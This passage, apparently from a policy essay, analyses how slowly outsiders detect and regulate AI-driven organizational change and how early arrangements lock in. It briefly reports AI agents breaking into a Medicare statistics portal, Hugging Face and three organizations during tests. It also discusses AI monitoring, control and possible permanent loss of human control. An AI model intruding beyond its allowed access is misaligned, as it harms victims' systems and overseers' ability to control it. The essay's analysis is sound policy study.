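| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
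| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | by 16 July | 16 July |
| Three organizations, during tests (Anthropic) | from April | by 30 July | — | 30 July |

A dash marks a missing date. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

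The Medicare case has the best records because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents them in chronological order. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 29 days after that. The agency first saw the email a day later because staff checked that inbox once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (The 84 days are counted from the American date, 18 June.) The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent, and the public heard five days after that.

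So for more than half of the 97 days, OpenAI had not found the incident either. It found the incident in a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the company for taking "way too long". But even if OpenAI had written to the agency on the day it documented the incident, the agency would have heard nearly eight weeks late.

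Hugging Face noticed much faster. It disclosed the attack three days after the attack ended, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Services Australia seems to have learned of its breach only from the email. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and a technology company is probably better at spotting intruders than the operator of an old statistics website. How soon a victim notices can therefore depend more on the size of the intrusion and the victim's skill than on the developer's honesty.

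These were incidents, and a reorganization is harder to notice in most ways. An intrusion happens on a particular day, breaks a rule and leaves traces on somebody else's computers. Loan officers who gradually stop rejecting recommendations break no rule and leave no such traces, and there is no particular day when the change happens. A company searching its records for misbehavior would have no reason to flag them. Unlike an intrusion, though, a reorganization is often something a company is proud of and announces early.

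### Signs outsiders can already read

The incidents of 2026 support Hanson's expectation that trouble with AI will appear early and on a small scale. They were frequent, minor in at least the Medicare case, and came long before software did most of the world's work. Disruptive failures can also be very hard to miss. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency was watching for anything like the Morris worm of 1988, but when it halted about a tenth of the early internet in under a day, the US government responded by setting up the first computer security emergency team.

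The argument for waiting is weaker when the changes go well for insiders. The conduits, for example, made money for years. If a developer's internal systems work perfectly, outsiders have no failures to learn from, even though the developer may be getting harder to restrain.

Outsiders do have other signs to read, such as leaks. The claim about Anthropic's model of May 2022 reached the public through a single employee, though not until 2023.

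Job advertisements can also show the change, since an employer that wants people to supervise AI agents usually has to say so to hire them. A company that stops advertising for junior staff may be handing their work to software. It may just be short of money, though, so the lack of advertisements is stronger evidence when sales are growing.

Purchases of computing power are hard to hide because data centers need land, electricity and planning permission, and listed companies report what they spend. If a developer's computing capacity tripled while its sales rose by half, an outsider could suspect that much of the new capacity was for internal use. But training a larger model for customers would look the same from outside. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose the share of computing power used to run models that goes to internal work. They also want to know how long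 the systems run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Voluntary reports are currently the most informative sign. Charnock and colleagues give several examples from before this autumn's larger disclosures. OpenAI said that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Anthropic published test results for Mythos before releasing it and said that staff had used it widely late in its development. Anthropic also let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new weaknesses. Such openness can benefit a developer because regulators and customers may trust it more and a public record makes its later claims easier to check.

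But a developer can stop reporting voluntarily whenever openness harms its interests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may attract regulators' attention if it admits its systems work with little human oversight, and that details of internal use could help competitors. The companies with the most to report may therefore have the strongest reasons not to. Voluntary reports also come from the few developers that outsiders already watch, and seldom from the organizations that buy their systems, such as an insurer or a county welfare office.

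Any estimate of $D$ is therefore partly a guess and depends heavily on the organization. For a developer as forthcoming as Anthropic, which published its August automation figures in September, $A$ can be a month or two, and $U$ may be a few months more while outsiders argue about what the figures mean. If the same developer stopped publishing such figures, $A$ would probably grow to between six months and something over a year, judging by past gaps between internal use and release, unless an insider disclosed the change sooner. For a bank or an agency that keeps its staff and its organization chart while software takes over the decisions, the closest precedent is the conduits, which suggest a delay of several years.

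## How long it takes to build an outside response

The response time $R$ starts once outsiders have recognized a problem. They then have to agree that it needs a new remedy, pass a law, turn the law into detailed rules, hire people who can apply them, and bring a first case, which they may have to defend in court for years. Some of these stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overestimates $R$. But a court or a new government can send the process back to an earlier stage.

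### Writing the rules

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments on it and then publish a final version. For GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), auditors who work for Congress chose 16 important rules and traced each one back to when the agency began work on it. The rules took just over four years on average. Those from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, took just over one year, and those from the Food and Drug Administration took seven. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19.

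The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a median of only 401 days, with 46 percent of rules taking less than a year. Much of the difference arises because Cato counts from when the agency announces a proposal. In most of GAO's 16 cases, the agency had by then already spent at least as long on the rule as it would need to finish it. Doubling Cato's figure to include that earlier work gives a little over two years. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, gives an average of 2.4 years for the rules with the largest economic effects, and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. GAO's sample was small and not representative, but two to four years seems a fair guess for an important rule. These figures all exclude rules that agencies abandoned.

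Legal scholars have long complained that procedure has "ossified" American rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee (2010) tested this claim on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely rejected it. They found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements may even have sped them up at first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies that many people who know the agencies' work well consider the problem serious. Both could be right, since an agency can issue hundreds of routine rules on time and still take a decade over one that a powerful industry opposes.

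Delay is also partly a choice. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), which covers more than 11,000 rules, presents evidence that agencies hurry when the political climate favors a rule and stall when it doesn't. This helps the case for waiting, because a frightened public might get its rules sooner than the averages suggest. But *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* finds that rules finished faster appear more likely to lose when challenged in court. In November 2021, for example, the workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later.

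### Europe's AI Act and the Illinois audits

The European Union's AI Act has gone through nearly all the stages in public. These dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Member governments agree on their position | December 2022 | 19 |
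| Council and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 31 |
| Council gives final approval | May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Enforcement of those duties begins | August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules begin for high-risk systems inside products | August 2028 | 87 |

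The high-risk rules matter most for organizational risk because they require human oversight of systems that help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. They will start to apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. Some of that time was a deliberate grace period for companies, so not all of it was due to slowness.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that EU laws of the period took an average of 17 months when the institutions agreed at first reading. The AI Act was also agreed at first reading, but it took more than twice as long. At the average pace, it would have been finished in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The Commission's original text had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. This supports Hanson, because the delay let legislators see what they were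 regulating. Even so, enforcement against the makers of such models started 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

Late technical standards delayed the next stage. Companies need the standards to know what counts as compliance, and authorities need them to know what to check. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by August 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission proposed an amending law in November 2025 to move the deadlines. The law firm Cooley dates that law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun. Those rules now start 16 months later than planned.

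The EU passed the postponement in eight months. From December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators can evidently move fast against a narrow harm that hardly anyone will defend.

The EU was also late in appointing its panel of independent scientific advisers, which was supposed to be in place by August 2025. Transformer's June 2026 newsletter *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the panel's 60 members were appointed that week, about two months before enforcement began.

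Illinois has been quicker, partly because it had laws to copy. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as based largely on the laws of California and New York. It takes effect in January 2027. Its main novelty is a yearly independent audit of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's criteria if that is later. Outsiders must therefore wait almost 18 months after the signing for the audits to begin. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which according to Transformer is weaker than checking whether the framework is any good. A developer could presumably hand much of its management to AI and still pass if its framework allowed this.

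Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, so state law can partly substitute for federal law. Congress has made little progress. A draft bill published in June would give the federal AI testing center 100 million dollars a year and require audits of whether developers' precautions are adequate. Transformer expected it to fail because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before an election, and Republican leaders also had doubts. Federal rules can also be dropped before they take effect. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed rule that would have required about five companies to report to the government every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

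### The East India Company

Governments have faced new kinds of organization before. The East India Company was a London trading firm with its own army. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes, which left a company that answered to its shareholders governing tens of millions of people.

Parliament held an inquiry within two years, and its first remedy was to take a share of the money, 400,000 pounds a year. A famine then killed millions in Bengal. The company's own finances finally led Parliament to pass a law. In 1772 the company could not pay its debts and asked the government for help, and Parliament attached conditions to the loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general with a council, set up a court in Calcutta and required the company to show ministers its letters from India.

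This first law worked badly. It let three hostile councillors outvote the governor-general for about two years. Ministers could read the company's letters but had no clear power to give it orders. The House of Lords defeated a stronger bill in 1783 after the king worked against it. Pitt's India Act of 1784 finally gave a government board the power to direct how the company ruled. That was 19 years after the company took over Bengal's taxes, and 17 years after Parliament's first inquiry.

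Letters took around half a year each way, which slowed the response. Many members of Parliament also owned the company's stock or had made their fortunes in its service, and the Treasury had come to like the company's yearly payment. The government got its chance to act in 1773 only because the company needed a loan. The people of Bengal, who had the most at stake, had no say in either Act.

### Railroads and trusts

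American railroads were among the first private firms to operate across many states, and farmers along a line often had no other way to ship their grain. Illinois and its neighbors began to regulate rates in the early 1870s. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, but in 1886 it ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. Railroad bills had been failing in Congress since the 1870s, but less than four months after the ruling, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created a federal commission. In 1897 the Court decided that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906, some 35 years after the first state laws.

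The Standard Oil Trust, formed in 1882, was a new form of organization. State law made it hard for one corporation to own others, so the shareholders of about 40 companies handed their stock to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business that controlled around 90 percent of the country's oil refining. Congress outlawed combinations in restraint of trade with the Sherman Act of 1890. Ohio's highest court ordered the state's Standard Oil company out of the trust in 1892, but by 1899 the owners had regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to permit such companies.

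For more than a decade, the federal government had the statute but few investigators. Congress set up a Bureau of Corporations in 1903. The bureau reported on Standard Oil in May 1906, the government sued in November, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in May 1911. The litigation took four and a half years, and the breakup order came 29 years after the trust was founded. By then, competition from new oil fields and new rivals had already cut the company's share of refining to about two-thirds.

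People remember these cases because control came so late, which makes them poor evidence of what usually happens. Governments at the time also had far smaller staffs than they do now. But insiders can still use the same methods, including having shareholders in the legislature and moving to a friendlier state.

### Responses that took days

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG 85 billion dollars the next day. The Treasury sent Congress a rescue plan that weekend, and the president signed a 700-billion-dollar version 13 days later. In March 2020 Congress created a loan program for small businesses, and banks were taking applications within a week.

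Rule-writing, which normally takes years, also sped up. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 55 major rules that agencies issued in response to the pandemic without first publishing a proposal for comment. For 41 of these rules, agencies relied at least partly on an exception, in the law since 1946, that lets them skip that step for "good cause". For the small-business loans, Congress had told the agency to skip that step.

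Everybody could see the damage in both crises, so it took only days to agree that a response was needed. Most of the legal powers already existed, and the Federal Reserve made its loan to AIG under a provision from 1932. The staff were also in place, and banks knew how to process loans. Many of the measures gave people money, which seldom provokes a lawsuit, and 30 of the 55 pandemic rules concerned the small-business loans. But at that speed, agencies reported the economic effects of only a third of the pandemic rules, compared with 93 percent of similar earlier rules.

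Governments can also restrain people quickly if the legal power to do so already exists. In England, ministers used a public health act from 1984 to close shops and confine people to their homes on 26 March 2020.

Permanently restraining the banks took much longer than rescuing them. Congress passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. Its Volcker rule restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Regulators finished writing the rule in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply. The remedy for the conduits described in the last section came somewhat faster. Critics had a name for the arrangement by August 2007, and new accounting and capital rules brought most conduits back onto the banks' books in early 2010. That makes $R$ about two and a half years, even with a financial crisis speeding up the response.

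A quiet change inside an organization differs from Lehman's failure because no single event makes everyone agree to act, and because the remedy would have to restrain an organization that may resist. If a visible disaster did force a quick response, much of the time for acting would probably have passed already.

### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

The figures so far suggest that a binding rule on organizations, starting without a statute, takes one and a half to three years for the law, one to four for the detailed rules and about one more before enforcement. The total is three and a half to eight years, without litigation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models fall within this range, at a little over five years. An agency that already has the power to make the rule can skip the first stage. This is a rough estimate, and a determined opponent could delay enforcement well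 beyond eight years.

AI developers are changing much faster. On Anthropic's own rough index, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. Even if the index exaggerates the pace threefold, and a change of this size takes 18 months, two to five such changes would fit into the time it takes to build a new regime. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules lasts nearly as long as one such change.

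A rule that takes a long time to make can still be useful when technology moves fast. Strict liability and a duty to report incidents do not need updating each time a better model appears, whereas rules that describe particular systems become outdated. Agencies could also use AI to draft rules and sort public comments, which might save months. But such help would have done little for Standard Oil's opponents, who were mostly waiting for courts and for a president willing to sue.

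### When to start building

Winter and Bullock claim that government capacity takes years to build. They say hiring is slow because AI companies can pay many times a government salary, American hiring procedures are outdated, and neither the EU nor the American government has shown much urgency. They don't support the claim about years with measured durations.

Britain is partly a counterexample. In April 2023 its government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. Thirteen months later the body that grew out of it, now the AI Security Institute, published its first tests of leading models. So a rich government determined to hire technical staff can do so in about a year. But the institute tested those models with the companies' cooperation and had no legal power to compel it. The Bureau of Corporations had legal powers and still needed three years to produce the evidence for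 a lawsuit. Winter and Bullock's claim therefore holds up better for authority and evidence than for expertise.

Under the rule Hanson gave AI Impacts, people should start on a field six years ahead if it takes six years to build. The difficulty is that nobody knows the date. If there is a constant chance $p$ each year that the need arises, the chance that it arises before the field is ready is

$$1-(1-p)^6.$$

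This is about 6 percent if $p$ is 1 percent, which many people would accept, and about 26 percent if $p$ is 5 percent. Both sides could therefore follow Hanson's rule and still disagree about whether to begin, because they disagree about $p$. The rule also uses a single building time for the whole field. A testing team takes a year and a statute might take five, so work on the statute should start first, although it is the part Hanson would least like to rush.

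The older cases give Hanson some support. Control of the railroads and Standard Oil was delayed mainly by a lack of legal power and of people to use it, rather than by ignorance. Farmers already understood the freight rates, and lawyers understood the trust. More research on railroads in 1871 would probably not have changed the Supreme Court's mind in 1886 or 1897. The responses of 2008 and 2020 were quick largely because earlier legislators had provided both the power and the people for other purposes. Legislators in 1932, for example, were not thinking about AIG. This history fits Hanson's advice to strengthen general institutions at least as well as it fits Winter and Bullock's call for capacity.

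How much of this preparation already exists depends on the organization. American bank supervisors have permanent staff inside the largest banks and can order a bank to change how it approves loans. No American agency has comparable power over an AI developer. The bank whose software quietly takes over its lending may therefore have a long $D$ but a fairly short $R$, while a developer that publishes its automation figures may have a short $D$ but an $R$ of several years.

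## How early arrangements become hard to reverse

Outsiders can take years to notice and respond to a change without lasting harm if they can still undo it when they act. The window $W$ ends when undoing the change would involve more expense and disruption than the people with power to order the reversal are willing to bear or impose on others. Reversal is usually easy at first and gets harder as people, equipment and rules adjust to the new arrangement. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied this in cases such as typewriters, railways and voluntary associations, so applying their work to AI takes some extrapolation.

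### An early lead that grows

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) works out what can happen when two such technologies compete. Arthur published the better-known version in 1989, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs from that version, which apply just as well to ways of organizing a firm.

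Suppose firms can rebuild themselves around AI in two ways. Under arrangement A, the staff keep enough practice to run the firm without the software. Under arrangement B, they don't. Half of all firms naturally prefer each. But every firm that adopts an arrangement helps the next one, because consultants, auditors and software makers learn to work with it. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ firms have already chosen each, the payoffs are:

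| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that prefer A | $10 + 0.1\,n_A$ | $8 + 0.1\,n_B$ |
| Firms that prefer B | $8 + 0.1\,n_A$ | $10 + 0.1\,n_B$ |

A firm that prefers B will choose A anyway if $8 + 0.1\,n_A > 10 + 0.1\,n_B$, which happens when A is more than 20 firms ahead. From then on every firm chooses A, so A's lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets more than 20 firms ahead.

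If firms arrive in random order, the lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails until one arrangement is 21 ahead. At the start, each has an even chance of winning. If 20 of the first 30 firms happen to prefer A, its chance rises to about 74 percent, although A is no better than before. This is called path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on early events that would otherwise have mattered little. The result is lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it costs too much, even if a better one exists.

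The model also shows why Arthur thought timing was so important for policy. When B has just pulled 21 firms ahead, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 is enough to win back a firm that prefers A, but once B is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 8, nearly as much as the arrangement was worth to begin with.

Reaching a lead of 21 takes 441 adoptions on average, so the window lasts about nine years if 50 firms reorganize each year, but less than one year if 500 do.

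Firms in this model cannot wait, look ahead or make agreements with one another, and nobody owns or promotes either arrangement. Arthur also noted that both options can survive if the benefits of popularity level off. So the model shows that chance can decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

### The QWERTY keyboard and its critics

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) describes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error while trying to stop his typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were selling designs that could not jam in that way. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

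David attributed QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people first learned on QWERTY machines. He identified three conditions for lock-in. First, a keyboard is of little use without a typist who knows it. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more worth buying, and each additional machine made the skill more worth learning. Third, manufacturers adapted to typists because they could change a layout quite cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn their skill.

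In an AI organization, software is probably easier to change than people. A firm can give a thousand agents new instructions in an afternoon, so some of its arrangements may be easier to reverse than those of a human bureaucracy. Reversal would be slow where people have to take back work they no longer know how to do.

The keyboard story has serious critics. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. By one account, Dvorak ran the experiment himself, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) describes how poor it was. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 who retrained on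 QWERTY gained only 28 percent. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected in principle, arguing that somebody can make money by arranging a switch to a better option whenever the switch is worth its cost. For example, the owner of a technology that improves with use can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. They concluded that an inferior arrangement survives only where switching would cost more than it gains, in which case keeping it is efficient. Puffert thinks they are right that retraining typists would not be worth the cost. But he also cites an ergonomics expert who puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about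 10 percent, and notes that they never answered David's point about typing instruction.

The objection in principle is less reassuring for outside control than for keyboards, because an investor can profit by selling a better keyboard, but it is hard to see who would profit from restoring outsiders' control over a bank. The owner of an AI system will promote the arrangement that earns the most, and the price its customers pay does not reflect outsiders' ability to restrain them.

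Puffert's account of British coal wagons shows how long a bad arrangement can last when the costs and benefits fall on different people. Replacing the small old wagons with large modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent. But the railways did not own most of the wagons. The law obliged them to carry these wagons or compensate their owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the fleet had changed. Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the wagons in 1915, but they stayed in use until the government nationalized the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War.

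### Why public bodies are harder still

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that increasing returns are especially common in politics. An employee with an unpleasant boss can look for another job, but a citizen usually cannot choose another tax office. Political action also depends on what other people do, so people stick with parties and associations that already have members. Laws bind even those who dislike them, and people plan their careers and savings around them. Those in authority can use it to change the rules in their own favor. Because politics has nothing like prices or profits, people find it hard to tell whether an arrangement is working.

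Pierson gives three reasons why early arrangements are harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Competition and learning do less to remove bad arrangements, politicians have short time horizons, and constitutions are often designed to make change difficult.

His evidence on persistence is suggestive. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American associations that had at some time enrolled about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But the other 30 had fallen below it, and an association can last because its members like it.

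A welfare ministry that rebuilds itself around AI could find it hard to go back. It has no competitor that still uses human caseworkers. A minister who pays to rehire them may leave office before anyone sees the benefit, and if a statute now bases payments on the software's output, legislators would have to vote to change it. Australia did abandon Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, after a few years, but it didn't have to rebuild the agency to do so.

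### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that people can control a technology early in its life but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it has become hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into economic life. In terms of the condition for waiting, the spread of a technology produces the evidence that ends $D$, but it also uses up $W$.

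In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) traced the inflexibility of technologies to several causes, including entrenchment, competition, lead times and scale. Entrenchment means that other things adapt to the technology. For example, carmakers designed engines around high-octane leaded petrol, so removing the lead meant changing engines and refineries too. Competition puts anyone who stops alone at a disadvantage. With a lead time of many years, a project's mistakes show up only after most of the money has gone. Scale matters because people get few chances to learn from small failures when a project consists of a few very large units.

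Competition and scale apply well to AI developers, who worry about falling behind and build enormous data centers. Long lead times apply less well, since developers can change software in days.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time looks doubtful for AI, which may never reach a settled, mature stage. A firm that replaces its AI system every year has a yearly chance to change how it uses AI. But it may replace the model and keep the rule that nobody reviews the model's decisions.

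### What would hold an AI organization in place

Take the bank whose loan officers now reject one of the software's recommendations in 100. For a while, most of them could still judge a loan without it. Suppose that 10 percent of them leave each year and that their replacements never learn to. The share who still have the skill after $t$ years is

$$0.9^{t},$$

which falls to a half after about six and a half years and to about a fifth after 15. Skills may also fade in those who stay. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors had found such growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction, and they found them in only 22 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

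Organizations can sometimes recover lost skills by paying for them. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons agency found that it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost everyone who knew the process had left. It worked the process out again, which cost about 69 million dollars extra and caused a delay of about a year. The agency knew the material could be made because it had made it before. A firm that never had human staff has no earlier arrangement to return to, so outsiders could only close it or build something new.

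The bank's customers and suppliers adapt too. Car dealers may come to rely on getting a loan approved while the buyer is still in the showroom. If a regulator made the bank go back to human review, which takes two days, the dealers would object, so some outsiders would now be on the bank's side. The bank can also use some of its savings on staff to lobby to keep the arrangement. Long contracts may give its AI supplier a claim to compensation, much as the law did for the owners of the coal wagons.

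Merged data and decision systems raise the cost in another way. If $k$ systems all exchange data with one another, they have

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

connections. Five systems have 10 connections and 20 systems have 190. Suppose that lending, fraud detection and staffing all depend on one model and one store of data. A regulator who wants people to take lending decisions again may find that the fraud checks depend on the lending scores, and that nobody on the staff can explain how.

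All four mechanisms are plausible, but hardly anybody has measured them in organizations that run largely on AI, because few such organizations exist.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, go much further. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. If people have AGI, they claim, then:

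1. People could preserve detailed statements of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

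These claims are about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it, and they do not claim it would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

The first claim is the most secure because computers can store many copies of a file and use them to repair errors. A statement of goals can therefore stay the same instead of changing as each generation teaches it to the next.

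To support the second claim, they have to show that the systems would keep following the stated goals. They suggest that an institution could restart an unaltered copy of an original system whenever a difficult decision comes up, or ask several systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. If each of three systems goes wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority goes wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if all three have the same flaw, they will go wrong together and the vote won't help. In an extreme case, an institution could forbid any reasoning that might lead its systems to new values.

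All of this assumes that people can give AI systems the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this alignment problem, though they suspect that people could with enough time and effort. This assumption is the weakest step of their argument. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancies, groups of agents behaved worse than single agents running on the same model, which suggests a further difficulty. If the assumption is wrong, outsiders are not necessarily better off. Finnveden and colleagues think that people who kept building more capable AI without solving the problem could permanently lose control to systems whose goals nobody chose. A middle case also seems possible, in which AI institutions drift about as much as human ones do.

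No ordinary firm or ministry is nearly as dominant as the third claim requires. The second claim matters more for organizational risk, over decades. Human organizations change partly because founders die, staff rebel and younger people want other things. The pulp company whose executives changed their minds after a Greenpeace protest is a small example. If AI made an organization's goals much more stable, outsiders could no longer count on it to change by itself. The "something outside" that might stop it would have to be law, competition, norms or politics.

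### Whether outsiders can pay to reverse it

Hanson's answer to entrenchment, in his second 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, is that control can be worth even a large cost of change. How much time this buys depends on how the cost grows. Suppose that reversing a change would cost 1 million dollars today and gets 50 percent more expensive each year, and that a government would pay up to 20 million. Then

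$$W = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.5} \approx 7.4\ \text{years}.$$

If the government were willing to pay ten times as much, it would have about 13 years to act. Slowing the growth in cost to 25 percent a year would gain it about as much time. But the cost may not grow for ever, since a bank has only so many lending skills to lose. If the cost levels off at 15 million dollars, the government never runs out of time to act, and Hanson is right.

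The break-up of AT&T is good evidence for his view. By the 1970s, the company had dominated American telephony for more than half a century and employed about a million people. The Justice Department sued it in November 1974 and settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became parts of seven independent regional firms. Phone service continued, though the local companies spent years refitting their exchanges so customers could choose freely between long-distance carriers.

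Several things made it easier to break up AT&T. Its local companies already had their own staff and accounts, so the government could separate them without taking each one apart. AT&T's shareholders received shares in the new companies, so they did not lose their wealth. A competitor, MCI, already sold long-distance service and wanted the break-up.

An earlier attempt to break up AT&T failed. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the company from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department had come to depend on Western Electric for weapons work and urged the Justice Department to drop the case. A settlement in 1956 required AT&T to license its patents and stay out of unregulated businesses, but let it keep Western Electric. The Defense Department's dependence did not make a break-up impossible. It objected again in 1981, but William Baxter, the official in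 charge of the later case, went ahead.

Reversals can also be undone. By the end of 2006, one of the seven original regional firms had bought AT&T, taken its name, and combined with three of the others. This did not restore the old monopoly, because mobile and cable companies had become competitors by then.

These cases suggest that Hanson's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Control has to be worth what it takes to get it for the people who can order the change, and they may not be the people who suffer from the lack of it. Spain still has a different railway gauge from France because of the cost of converting, which Puffert puts at about 5 billion dollars.

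### What shortens or lengthens the window

People can sometimes reverse an old arrangement easily if they all act together. In 1886, railroads across the American South moved one rail inward by about three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track, and did most of the work in two days. They had agreed on a date and prepared the track and many of the wheels in advance. A railroad that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbors. Similarly, a bank that is alone in returning to human review loses customers to faster banks, so reversal remains practical for longer if a regulator can order all banks to change at once.

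Fast adoption, high staff turnover and dependence on a single supplier shorten the window for reversing early arrangements. Clear boundaries between systems lengthen it, as they did at AT&T. *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions* (alamerton, 2025) proposes rotating an organization's leaders and having outsiders audit its decisions, on the theory that a stable group of executives who have won a dominant position will try to keep it. alamerton describes the post as speculation after about five hours of thought, and it tests neither idea.

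AI could also give outsiders more time to act by making early arrangements easier to reverse. The same systems that entangle a bank's software might be able to map the connections, write the missing documentation and help train new loan officers. This helps only if the bank lets outsiders use such systems, or if the outsiders have equally good ones of their own.

The loss of human skill suggests a window of very roughly five to 15 years for the bank. $D + R$ was about six years for the conduits of the 2000s. If it took as long for the bank, outsiders might be just in time or somewhat late. The window could be much shorter if the bank dismissed its loan officers in the first year.

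An AI developer's window is harder to estimate. The developer still employs many people who did research before AI took over much of the work, but their knowledge goes out of date as methods change, perhaps sooner than new binding rules could take effect. A government with the legal power could shut down a data center in a day, but would find this much harder to justify once hospitals, banks and its own ministries relied on the systems running there.

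## The option value of waiting and of restraint

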